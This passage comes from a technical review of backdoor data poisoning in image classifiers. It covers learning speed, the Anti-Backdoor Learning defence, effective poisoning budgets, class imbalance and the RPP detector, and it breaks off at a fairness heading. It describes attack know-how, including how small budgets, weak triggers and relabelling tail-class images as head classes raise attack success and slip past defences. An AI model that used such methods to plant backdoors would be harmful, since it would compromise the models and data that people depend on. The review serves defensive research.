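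Some automated defences do little against this attack because it gives every class a backdoor. SPECTRE removes suspicious images from only one class, so on ImageNet it could remove at most 0.1% of the poison. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that stands out from the others, and it reduced the ASR of the 2,000-image attack only from 80.1% to 70.1%.

A defender who searches the whole dataset has more evidence to work with, since thousands of images carry a visible grid in the same corner. But one such method, STRIP, still missed 39% of the triggered images when set to flag 10% of clean ones, which would be about 128,000 false alarms on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues add that an attacker could choose a less visible trigger, though that trigger would need more poisoned images to work as well.

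## How the speed of learning differs between poisoned and clean images

A network trained on a poisoned dataset learns both to recognise ordinary images (the *clean task*) and to assign triggered images to the target class (the *backdoor task*). *Learning balance* describes how evenly training progresses on the two tasks. The balance favours the backdoor if the average loss is close to zero on poisoned images but still high on clean ones. This often happens early in training, and some defences use this difference in loss to find the poisoned images.

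### Why a network can learn the trigger first

For each image, training computes a *gradient*, which indicates how to change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that image. It then averages the gradients over a batch. The gradients for pictures of birds, trucks and cats differ, so they partly cancel out. Poisoned images all pair the same pattern with the same label, so their gradients are largely aligned.

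If $m$ gradients of length 1 point in the same direction, their sum has length $m$, but if they point in unrelated directions, its length is only about $\sqrt{m}$. One hundred identical gradients therefore change the network's weights as much as about 10,000 unrelated ones. The real advantage of poisoned images is smaller, because clean images of the same class share features and their gradients partly agree too.

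Wu and colleagues measured this agreement with the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*. For a single parameter whose gradient on a randomly chosen image is $g$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{GSNR}=\frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}.$$

They used a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and averaged the ratio over all parameters. The ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially early in training. The poisoned images also had gradients with larger norms, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

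The trigger is also simple enough for a very small network to learn. Zhu and colleagues tracked eight attacks on a network with a shallow side branch, which their defence uses to absorb the backdoor. The gradients at the outputs of the side and main branches started about equal in size and stayed that way for clean images. For poisoned images, the side branch's gradient grew to more than 20 times the main branch's with BadNets and more than 1,000 times with SIG. Part of this difference comes from a component in the side branch that concentrates on conspicuous regions of the image. Without the rest of the defence, the main network eventually learns the backdoor too.

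### Loss curves and their exceptions

The best-known evidence comes from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each at a 10% poisoning rate. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. With the BadNets patch, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at a 5% poisoning rate than at 1%, and faster still at 10%.

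Li and colleagues conclude that a network learns stronger attacks faster, but their results for the attacks that were learned more slowly support this only in part. One of these, feature collision, had the lowest ASR of the nine attacks at 88.5%, while SIG and another still exceeded 99%. A backdoor that is learned slowly at first can therefore still be strong at the end of training.

Wu and colleagues found that the network usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, and that the difference grew with the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. But in some BadNets experiments, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the finished backdoor had a high ASR. They suspect the cause is *data augmentation*, the random changes that developers make to training images to add variety. Random cropping, for example, can cut a small trigger patch out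 of the corner of an image, so the trigger would appear less often in training. Li and colleagues trained their attacked networks without augmentation, which may be why they saw no such exceptions. But the two studies also used different networks, so a proper test would train the same network with and without augmentation.

Forgetting events follow a similar pattern. With the blended trigger, poisoned images had fewer forgetting events as the poisoning rate and trigger strength increased, but they had fewer than clean images only when both were large enough. A small poison set, or one with a faint trigger, can therefore have gradients that agree well even though the network learns the trigger unstably.

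*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It can indicate how much of an image a network retains, whereas a loss curve shows only how well the network predicts the label. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated mutual information between the input image and the network's last hidden layer. With a blended trigger at a 10% rate, the poisoned images soon formed a compact cluster in that layer, and their mutual information fell almost to zero. The network had apparently discarded the picture and kept only the trigger. BadNets images also formed a cluster early but later split into smaller groups, which suggests that the network retained some of their original content.

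Other attacks did not produce a separate cluster at the start. Images poisoned with WaNet's slight warping stayed mixed with clean ones early in training. Those from the clean-label attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry were scattered at first and gradually merged into the target class.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the target class as a whole carried almost the same amount of information about its images as the other classes, because it contained fewer poisoned images. Liu and colleagues also scored how far the target class and its clean and poisoned parts differed from the other classes during training. When the rate fell from 10% to 1%, this score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 for BadNets and from 0.44 to 0.54 for the blended trigger. A smaller budget may therefore make the poison harder to detect in the class average while making the individual poisoned images more unusual. A defender could not use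 the score directly, since computing it requires knowing which images are poisoned.

### Accurate classifiers without a working backdoor

If a model can learn the backdoor and the clean task at different speeds, it might also learn one without the other. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, looked for such cases by gradually increasing the weight of the poison. Their classifier minimises

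$$L_{\text{clean}}(w)+\beta\,L_{\text{poison}}(w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters, $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They raised $\beta$ from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which includes it fully, and plotted the loss on triggered test images. A steep curve means that the poison needs little weight to plant the backdoor. This kind of speed differs from the one in a loss curve, because $\beta$ measures the weight of the poison and not the time spent training.

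Cinà and colleagues first tested simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images per pair. The curves were steeper with more poison, larger or more visible triggers, and a weaker penalty. With suitable settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images but the trigger mostly failed, because learning the backdoor as well as the clean task requires a more complex decision rule, which a strong penalty prevents. Fewer settings were safe against stronger triggers. Cinà and colleagues advise developers to accept a small loss of accuracy for this protection.

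They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks on the ten classes of Imagenette. The trigger was meant to make the networks label images from each class as the next class, so the poisoned images were divided among ten target classes.

| Poisoning rate | Passes through the data | ResNet18, ASR | ResNet18, clean accuracy | ResNet50, ASR | ResNet50, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 72.0% | 97.8% |
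| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

The smaller network had almost 96% clean accuracy when its backdoor still failed more than half the time. Tripling the amount of poisoned data raised the attack success rate by 46 points and changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Stopping training early gave some protection at the 5% poisoning rate but lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, and it hardly helped at 15%.

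Cinà and colleagues propose measuring vulnerability by the slope of the curve at $\beta=0$, scaled to a maximum of 1. For these networks, the slope was at least 0.90 in every case, so it barely distinguishes a backdoor that works 42% of the time from one that works 95% of the time.

### Finding poison by its low loss

If the network learns poisoned images first, a defender could find them by looking for the images with the lowest loss early in training. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack that poisoned 10% of the images. After 20 passes over the training set, they isolated the 500 images (1%) with the lowest loss. Only 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected in a random sample, because the network had also learned many clean images by then.

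Their defence, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL), widens the gap by setting a floor for the loss. If $\ell$ is the loss on an image and $\gamma$ is the floor, early training minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell .$$

When an image's loss falls below $\gamma = 0.5$, ABL flips the sign of the loss so that training pushes it back up. This keeps the loss of clean images near $\gamma$, while the loss of poisoned images drops so quickly that it still falls below the threshold. With this threshold, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned. ABL then trains normally to recover accuracy and finally makes the network unlearn the isolated images by raising their loss. This reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 3.0%, and the average across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%.

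Other researchers have had less success with ABL. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that WaNet still had an ASR of 55.8% on ResNet18 after ABL, and that average clean accuracy on that network was about five points lower than without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues measured ASRs above 95% after ABL for two of five attacks.

Some clean images have a loss as low as poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold separates them exactly. Zhao and Wressnegger address this by training a network to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, starting with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss. If this half contains all the poison, its poisoning rate doubles from 10% to 20%, which makes the backdoor easier to learn and the poisoned images easier to recognise in the next round. After several rounds, they train a new network on the images they judge to be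 clean. The ASR was below 2% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the undefended network's. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several other extensions of ABL, including one that gradually reduces the number of clean images it isolates by mistake.

All these results depend on the poison being easy to learn, and most come from large budgets. Wu and colleagues ran ABL on CIFAR-10 against the clean-label attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set, but none were at 5%. Choosing 500 images at random at the 5% rate would have caught about 25 poisoned ones. This comparison between rates probably exaggerates the effect of the budget, because at 10% the attacker has altered every image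 in the target class, so any 500 images from that class would be poisoned.

Li and colleagues report better results for ABL at lower poisoning rates. At 1%, it reduced the ASR to 13.4% or less for all six attacks they tested, and to 8.6% for the blended trigger, compared with 16.2% at a 10% rate. But 1% is 500 images, the same number that ABL isolates. If an attacker needs only 20, at least 480 of the isolated images are clean, and making the network unlearn them could lower its accuracy. The 20 poisoned images also might not be among the 500 with the lowest loss, because such a small set has little influence on early training.

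An attacker who poisons very few examples may also fail to plant a backdoor. In an MNIST experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the attacker poisoned 50 images of the digits 0 to 4. The researchers then added the trigger to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had not poisoned. The share of these that the network assigned to the target class fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the number of clean training images grew from 5,000 to 9,000. With 9,000 clean images and batches of 64, about 70% of batches would contain no poisoned image. The backdoor hardly worked on these digits in either case, so the drop is only weak evidence that extra clean data dilutes the poison. The drop does fit the paper's conclusion that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them.

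A larger poisoning budget tends to make the model learn the backdoor faster and the poisoned images easier to isolate. With a very small budget, the poisoned images may escape a test based on early loss, provided the trigger still works with so few of them. Defenders who test such a method only at a 10% poisoning rate cannot know whether it would catch an attack that needs far fewer images.

### How weighting changes the effective budget

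The same number of poisoned images can have more or less influence on training, depending on how the training procedure weights them. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. Averaging the loss over each group separately and adding the two averages gives

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell_i+\frac{1}{500}\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\ell_j .$$

Li and colleagues write ordinary training as the sum of two averages, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned images. This is a convenient way to show the two tasks, but if a developer used the formula literally with 50,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, each poisoned image would count 100 times as much as a clean one. Ordinary training averages over all 50,500 images and gives each the same weight.

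If each of $P$ poisoned images counts $v$ times as much as each of $N_c$ clean ones, the *effective poisoning rate* is

$$\frac{vP}{N_c+vP}.$$

In the example, the poisoned images' share of the total weight is 0.99% with equal weights and 50% with separate averages. The $\beta$ of Cinà and colleagues can also change this share. If the losses are sums over images, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives 150 poisoned images the same total weight as 75 images at full weight.

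Weighting can also help the defender. In its last stage, ABL subtracts the average loss on the isolated images from the average loss on the rest. At a 10% poisoning rate, the other 49,500 images include 4,500 poisoned ones, which have a combined weight of 0.09. The 500 isolated images have a combined weight of 1 in the opposite direction, which helps explain how unlearning them can remove a backdoor planted with 5,000 images. At a 70% rate, the remaining poisoned images have a combined weight of 0.70, and two of the four attacks tested still had ASRs of 62% and 69% after ABL.

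*Resampling* changes the budget in a similar way. Drawing each poisoned image 100 times as often has the same average effect as multiplying its weight by 100. Neither method adds new images, so 500 images with an effective count of 50,000 are still less varied than 50,000 different ones. Weights may also affect the speed of learning more than the final result, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss left to reweight.

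Developers don't know which images are poisoned, so they would change the effective budget only by accident. For example, a training method that gives extra weight to images with a high loss reduces the influence of poison that the network has already learned and increases the influence of poison that it has not yet learned. Balancing methods for long-tailed data, in which some classes have far more images than others, usually set weights by class, so the influence of each poisoned image depends on the size of the class whose label it carries.

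## How unequal class sizes change the effect of the same budget

Most of the experiments described so far used classes of equal or nearly equal size, but real datasets are rarely so balanced. A road camera records far more cars than strollers, and a hospital has far more scans of healthy people than of patients with a rare disease. In such data, the same number of poisoned images can barely change a large class but outnumber the clean images in a small one.

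Let $I$ be the imbalance ratio, the largest class size divided by the smallest. *Head classes* have many training images and *tail classes* have few. Researchers usually create imbalance by removing images from a balanced dataset. In a *long-tailed* dataset, each class is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, so with $K$ classes, the number of images in class $i$ is

$$n_i=n_1\,I^{-(i-1)/(K-1)}.$$

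With *step imbalance*, classes come in only two sizes. The test set usually stays balanced, so a tail class counts as much toward clean accuracy as a head class.

### A 1% budget in ten unequal classes

Suppose the sizes of ten classes fall exponentially from 5,000 images in the largest to 50 in the smallest, an imbalance ratio of 100. The training set has about 12,400 images, so a 1% poisoning rate is 124 images. The third column below assumes a dirty-label attack that gives all 124 the label of the class in question. The last column assumes the attacker picks the images to poison at random from the whole set.

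| Class, by size | Clean images | Target-class share if it is the target | Average number of images taken from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5,000 | 2.4% | 50 |
| 5th | 646 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 8th | 139 | 47% | 1.4 |
| 10th | 50 | 71% | 0.5 |

Adding 124 poisoned images to the largest class changes it little, but adding them to the smallest class, which has only 50 images, makes most of that class poisoned. If the attacker instead picks images to poison at random from the whole dataset, about 1% of each class is chosen, and there is a 61% chance that none come from the smallest class. A clean-label attacker could not use the full budget on the smallest class because it has too few images. If the developer weighted the classes equally to correct the imbalance, the 124 images would carry about 7% of the total training weight if added to the smallest class and 0.24% if added to the largest.

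### The argument that imbalance hinders attacks

In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that long-tailed data make backdoors harder to plant. When the images to poison are chosen at random, few come from tail classes, so the network has little opportunity to learn that the trigger overrides those classes' features. The losses on clean and poisoned images also compete. If the target is a head class, the network must fit many clean and many poisoned images under one label, although they look quite different. If the target is a tail class, the poisoned images dominate it. Developers also often compensate for scarce tail images with strong random data augmentation, which can distort the trigger.

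Their own attack, D²AO, augments clean and poisoned images differently. For clean images, it strengthens augmentation in classes the network classifies well and weakens it in the others. For poisoned images, a small selection network tends to select weak changes suited to each image. Another network, trained together with the classifier, generates a faint trigger for each image. This requires control of training, so the attack falls outside the data-only threat model.

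Pang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, long-tailed versions of the usual datasets, with imbalance ratios of 50 and 10. They compared it with WaNet, with IAB, which also generates a trigger for each image, and with two clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry. The four older attacks used a class-by-class augmentation method designed for long-tailed data. The table gives the average ASR for target classes in the largest, middle and smallest thirds of the classes.

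| Attack | CIFAR10-LT, large | CIFAR10-LT, middle | CIFAR10-LT, small | CIFAR100-LT, large | CIFAR100-LT, middle | CIFAR100-LT, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²AO | 96.7% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| WaNet | 95.1% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| IAB | 93.5% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 90.8% | 84.6% | 41.4% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
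| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 86.7% | 94.8% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 46.6% | 4.6% |

D²AO had the highest ASR in every column, and its average clean accuracy was within 2.5 points of every other attack's. But the table hardly supports the argument that imbalance hinders dirty-label attacks. WaNet and IAB had an ASR above 92% for every group of target classes, and without results for the same attacks on balanced data, we can't tell whether imbalance weakened them.

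Small source classes weren't consistently harder to attack either. When the target was a large class, WaNet succeeded on 95.7% of images from small classes and 93.4% of those from large ones, while IAB succeeded on 92.3% and 94.4%. This may be because both attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%, or about 1,400 images in CIFAR10-LT, so even a class of 100 images would supply about ten. At a 1% rate it would supply one, and the scarcity that Pang and colleagues describe could then matter.

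Augmenting the poisoned images also had mixed results. With the largest class as the target, the ASR of D²AO was 94.7% without augmentation, 98.2% at the second level of strength and 92.8% at the fourth. With a middle-sized target class, ASR was highest at the fourth level.

### Relabelling tail images as the head class

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with an attacker who can only poison data. They added a BadNets trigger to images from the nine smaller classes of an imbalanced MNIST and relabelled them as the largest class. The ASR rose as the imbalance ratio increased from 1 to 200, with the budget fixed at 18 poisoned images under step imbalance and 45 in a long-tailed dataset.

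The largest class kept its roughly 6,000 images throughout, so the 18 poisoned images were always about 0.3% of the target class. The main difference was the number of clean images in the other classes, and adding more of them lowered the ASR. Longer training on the larger datasets is an unlikely cause, since it should have helped the network learn the trigger. The result looks like dilution, but a change in the network's ordinary mistakes could also produce it.

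Imbalance also increased the ASR at a fixed poisoning rate. At 0.3%, the balanced dataset contains about 180 poisoned images, while the one with an imbalance ratio of 200 contains fewer than 20. Lin and colleagues varied the length of the trigger, measured as a vector of pixel changes, and found these ASRs under step imbalance:

| Trigger length | $I=1$ | $I=2$ | $I=10$ | $I=100$ | $I=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
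| 0.8 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 33.7% | 37.8% | 30.5% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 69.6% | 84.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Class imbalance has the largest effect with triggers of medium strength. With the longest trigger, the attack already works on balanced data. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a strong trigger, the ASR was above 99% at every imbalance ratio. An experiment with only strong triggers could therefore miss the effect.

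Lin and colleagues found the same pattern as with BadNets in eight other attacks with weak triggers. At the same 0.3% rate, each attack had a higher ASR at a ratio of 200 than on balanced data. For WaNet, ASR rose from 35.8% to 55.1%.

### How much of this is majority bias?

A classifier trained on unequal classes tends to choose the larger one when it is unsure. For an ideal classifier, Bayes' rule shows by how much. If $t$ is the target class, $s$ the source class, and $n_t$ and $n_s$ their numbers of training images, then

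$$\ln\frac{P(t\mid x)}{P(s\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid s)}+\ln\frac{n_t}{n_s}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the image, and the second is the advantage the target class gets from the class sizes. If the target class is 100 times as large, the second term is 4.6, so an image that fits both classes equally well is 100 times as likely to belong to the target. This advantage offsets some of the image's evidence for its true class, so a trigger has less to overcome. But the same bias also causes the model to misclassify some tail-class images as the target without any trigger, which raises the baseline ASR.

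Networks trained without poison show this bias. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2025) proposes the *False Head Rate*, which measures how often a classifier puts tail-class images in head classes. Li and Zhang consider this mistake very likely with existing methods. *Mix from Failure* (2024) describes the same tendency between similar classes of different sizes. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR10-LT confuses rare man-made objects with common ones and rare animals with common animals. The baseline ASR therefore depends on which head class the attacker chooses, and should be highest for a class that resembles many tail classes.

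Lin and colleagues do not report ASR for unpoisoned networks. They measure ordinary performance with AUC, which can't substitute for that baseline because it measures how well a network ranks images by their scores. AUC can be high even if the network assigns many tail images to the head class. With the shortest trigger, majority bias could account for most of the rise from 14.3% to 36.0%.

A bias towards the head class is less likely to explain the results for a trigger of length 4, where the ASR rose by 60 points. The ASR of 36.0% for the shortest trigger suggests that at most about a third of the test images go to the head class without much help from the trigger. But a stronger trigger can also make images harder to recognise, and an uncertain network would again favour the head class. When Lin and colleagues added heavy noise to triggered CIFAR-10 images, the ASR fell to 68.3% for the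 balanced network but only to 93.1% at an imbalance ratio of 200. Either the backdoor in the imbalanced network withstood noise better, or that network assigned unrecognisable images to the largest class.

*Logit adjustment*, a training method that corrects the scores for class frequency, provides a partial test of whether majority bias helps attacks on head classes. If it does, removing the bias should lower the ASR for head-class targets and raise it for tail-class targets. Pang and colleagues found this pattern for two of the dirty-label attacks on CIFAR10-LT. For IAB, the ASR fell from 93.5% to 74.8% with a large target class and rose from 93.9% to 97.5% with a small one. On images from small source classes, IAB's ASR against large targets fell from 92.3% to 64.1%. WaNet's ASR changed in the same directions, but by no more than 3 percentage points.

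When Lin and colleagues ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, logit adjustment lowered the ASR only from 99.7% to 94.3%. Majority bias therefore matters much more in some attacks than in others, and a backdoor with a strong trigger can still work without it.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) reports an extreme case, using sound recordings turned into pictures of frequency over time. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and stamped a white square on their pictures. The network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not they had the square. This is a highly successful backdoor by the usual definition, even though the trigger contributed nothing.

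Dahme gives a baseline of about 0%, which would make the false labels responsible for nearly all the errors. That figure is doubtful because overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% in a companion experiment with the same number of false labels and no square. If the network had recognised trucks before, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by more than two points. Some of the reported budgets also exceed the number of trucks available, since the largest relabels 192 and the training set has only about 182. The experiment still shows how misleading a high ASR can be. Testing the same network on the same images without the trigger is a simple check, though it doesn't account for images that the trigger merely makes harder to recognise.

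### Why the two findings differ

The results disagree mostly because the attacks differed. In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues always moved tail images into the head class, so class sizes favoured the attacker. Pang and colleagues averaged over target classes of all sizes and took most of their dirty-label poison from head classes. They also used strong augmentation, poisoned over a thousand images and let the attacker control training. In the MNIST experiments, the attacker controlled only the data and poisoned as few as 18 images.

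Only Lin and colleagues varied the imbalance ratio. Their results make it likely that imbalance helps an attacker who relabels tail images as a head class, but the size of the effect is uncertain because baselines are missing. Imbalance may plausibly hinder dirty-label attacks when the budget is small, but this has not been tested directly. A test would combine several imbalance ratios with head and tail classes as both source and target, and train an unpoisoned network for every combination.

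### Clean-label attacks on small classes

Small target classes are a clearer obstacle for clean-label attacks because they limit how many images can be poisoned. On CIFAR10-LT, Pang and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, which meant more than 1,000 images for each large class but only 50 for the smallest. The ASR of both clean-label attacks fell by about half or more from the largest third of classes to the smallest third.

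Attacks can still succeed despite this limit. On CIFAR100-LT, Pang and colleagues poisoned 80% of the target class and doubled the strength of SIG, which reached an ASR of 90.1% even when the target was among the smallest third of classes, where 80% of a class is between 40 and about 86 images. The model's bias toward larger classes also makes attacks on a tail class less effective. Logit adjustment, which corrects for this bias, raised SIG's ASR for small targets on CIFAR10-LT from 41.4% to 72.8%. A developer who corrects the imbalance can therefore make some clean-label attacks on rare classes more effective.

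Nguyen and colleagues tested target classes of four sizes in the GTSRB traffic-sign data, whose classes naturally differ in size. Each time, they used SIG to poison 10% of the target class, choosing the images either at random or with a public network that identifies unusual ones.

| Images in target class | Poison count | ASR, random images | ASR, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
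| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

The attack was much more successful on the two larger classes, although the target-class share was the same in every row. But the ASR did not fall steadily as classes got smaller. With random images, it was almost ten times as high for the smallest class as for one twice its size. Each row is a single traffic sign, so the classes differ in appearance as well as size. A sign that resembles many others could have a higher baseline ASR, and without unpoisoned networks for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 16.30% came from the 15 poisoned images.

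### Defences that rely on balanced classes

Imbalance also makes poisoned images harder to find. Lin and colleagues compared 12 existing defences with their own method, RPP, on CIFAR-10 under step imbalance. They used the recommended settings for each defence and kept the backdoor's ASR above 90%. For BadNets, the table gives the percentage of poisoned images detected, followed by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

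| Defence | $I=1$ | $I=10$ | $I=100$ | $I=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 50.8 / 3.8 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 / 19.3 | 95.9 / 84.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| STRIP | 98.5 / 10.3 | 63.4 / 19.7 | 49.5 / 22.4 | 18.6 / 20.1 |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4 / 4.5 | 91.2 / 14.1 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 17.8 |
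| RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

Activation clustering groups images by their internal features, and it can miss a handful of poisoned images in a class of thousands. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for images whose loss is low early in training, but a network can quickly reach a low loss on clean head-class images by favouring that class. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and flags images whose predicted class stays the same. When the network is strongly biased towards the majority class, its prediction for clean images often stays the same too, which explains the many false alarms.

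Lin and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to head classes dominating the statistics. The smaller number of poisoned images probably also contributes. At the 0.3% poisoning rate they used in several CIFAR-10 tests, balanced data would contain 150 poisoned images, while data with an imbalance ratio of 200 would contain about 16. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of poisoned images would separate the two causes.

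Defences that inspect a finished network also struggle. Pang and colleagues tested two detectors meant to tell backdoored networks from clean ones on CIFAR10-LT, and the detectors' accuracy was between 35% and 56%, no better than guessing. CLP, the repair method that needs no images, lowered WaNet's ASR from 93.0% to 67.6% but also cut clean accuracy from 74.6% to 53.6%. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) suggests a reason, since it treats backdoors and class imbalance as two causes of overfitting. This overfitting can give one class an unusually large margin, or lead in score. A detector that looks for such a margin could therefore mistake an ordinary head class for a backdoor target.

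### Testing each image with noise

RPP, short for Randomized Probability Perturbation, tests images one at a time instead of comparing groups. The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect dataset, then adds random noise to each image and records how much the predicted probabilities change. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $x$, and $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_J$ are random noise patterns, the score is

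$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\bigl|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\varepsilon_j)\bigr| .$$

Lin and colleagues used three noise patterns per image. A strong trigger keeps the prediction stable, so poisoned images should have low scores. The defender sets the threshold by scoring a small set of images known to be clean. With 100 such images and a chosen error rate of $\alpha=0.05$, RPP flags every image that scores at or below the sixth-lowest clean score.

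The method guarantees an average false-positive rate of at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of known clean images. With $n=100$, the limit is 6.0%. It applies only if the known clean images and the clean images under inspection have the same distribution of scores. In the main experiments, the rate was often well above the limit, reaching 29.6% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the preliminary network has trained on the images under inspection but not on the known clean ones. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, which would give those images lower scores. When Lin and colleagues drew both groups from images outside the training set, the rate stayed within the limit.

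False alarms matter more when few images are poisoned. With an imbalance ratio of 200 and a 0.3% poisoning rate, the CIFAR-10 training set would have about 5,200 images, 16 of them poisoned. At the rates in the table, RPP would catch about 13 of the poisoned images and wrongly flag about 745 clean ones.

Lin and colleagues also present a guarantee that RPP detects every sufficiently long trigger. The required length is

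$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p-q)-\Phi^{-1}(p_0)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function, $p$ the probability that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class, and $q$ the detection threshold. $p_0$ is an upper limit on the chance that the network assigns a noisy version of the untriggered image to that class. The threshold was about 0.5 for balanced data but only 0.001 at a ratio of 200, because the probabilities for clean images hardly changed either. With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.99$ and $p_0=0.1$, the required length rises from 1.3 to 3.6.

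The published proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It assumes that a poisoned image's score is low enough for detection and derives that the trigger must have at least this length. This shows that the length is necessary for detection, but not that it is sufficient. A defender also couldn't calculate this minimum length without knowing the trigger. The support for RPP therefore comes from the experiments.

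The results of those experiments are encouraging but uneven. At a ratio of 200, RPP detected 41.5% to 83.3% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it detected 74.8% to 87.1%, with false-positive rates of 10.9% to 24.3%.

An attacker who knows about RPP can weaken the trigger to make its effect less stable. Lin and colleagues found that the weaker trigger needed a poisoning rate of 10% to keep the attack success rate above 90%. Against this attack, RPP detected 99.7% of the poisoned images in balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. RPP also needs clean images that represent every class, and Lin and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative set could cause more false alarms in some classes than in others. Representative images are hardest to collect for tail classes, which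 have few images.

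## Who bears the harm that average accuracy hides

Clean accuracy and ASR are averages over test images, so a model with good averages can still fail badly on one class or one group of people. *Fairness* here means how evenly the harm from poisoning, and from defences against it, falls on different classes or groups. Classes and groups can differ in how much clean accuracy they lose, how often the trigger works on their images, and how much of their clean data a defence removes by mistake.

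Let $A_c$ be a model's accuracy on the clean test images of class $c$. The worst-class accuracy is $\min_c A_c$, and the gap between the best and worst class is $\max_c A_c-\min_c A_c$. Some classes are harder than others even without poison, so the figures need an unpoisoned model for comparison. Exposure to the backdoor can differ too, and the ASR for a single source class $s$ measures it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_s=\frac{\text{number of test images with } y=s \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test images with } y=s}.$$

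For wrongful removal, the matching figure is the share of each class's clean images that a defence flags.

Classes are the answers a model can give, whereas groups, such as age groups in a collection of portraits, can cut across classes. *Equalized odds*, a formal criterion of group fairness, requires a yes-or-no classifier to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. Equal accuracy across classes does not guarantee this. A classifier that tells men from women could be 95% accurate on both and still make most of its mistakes on people over 60.

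### How a failing class disappears in the average

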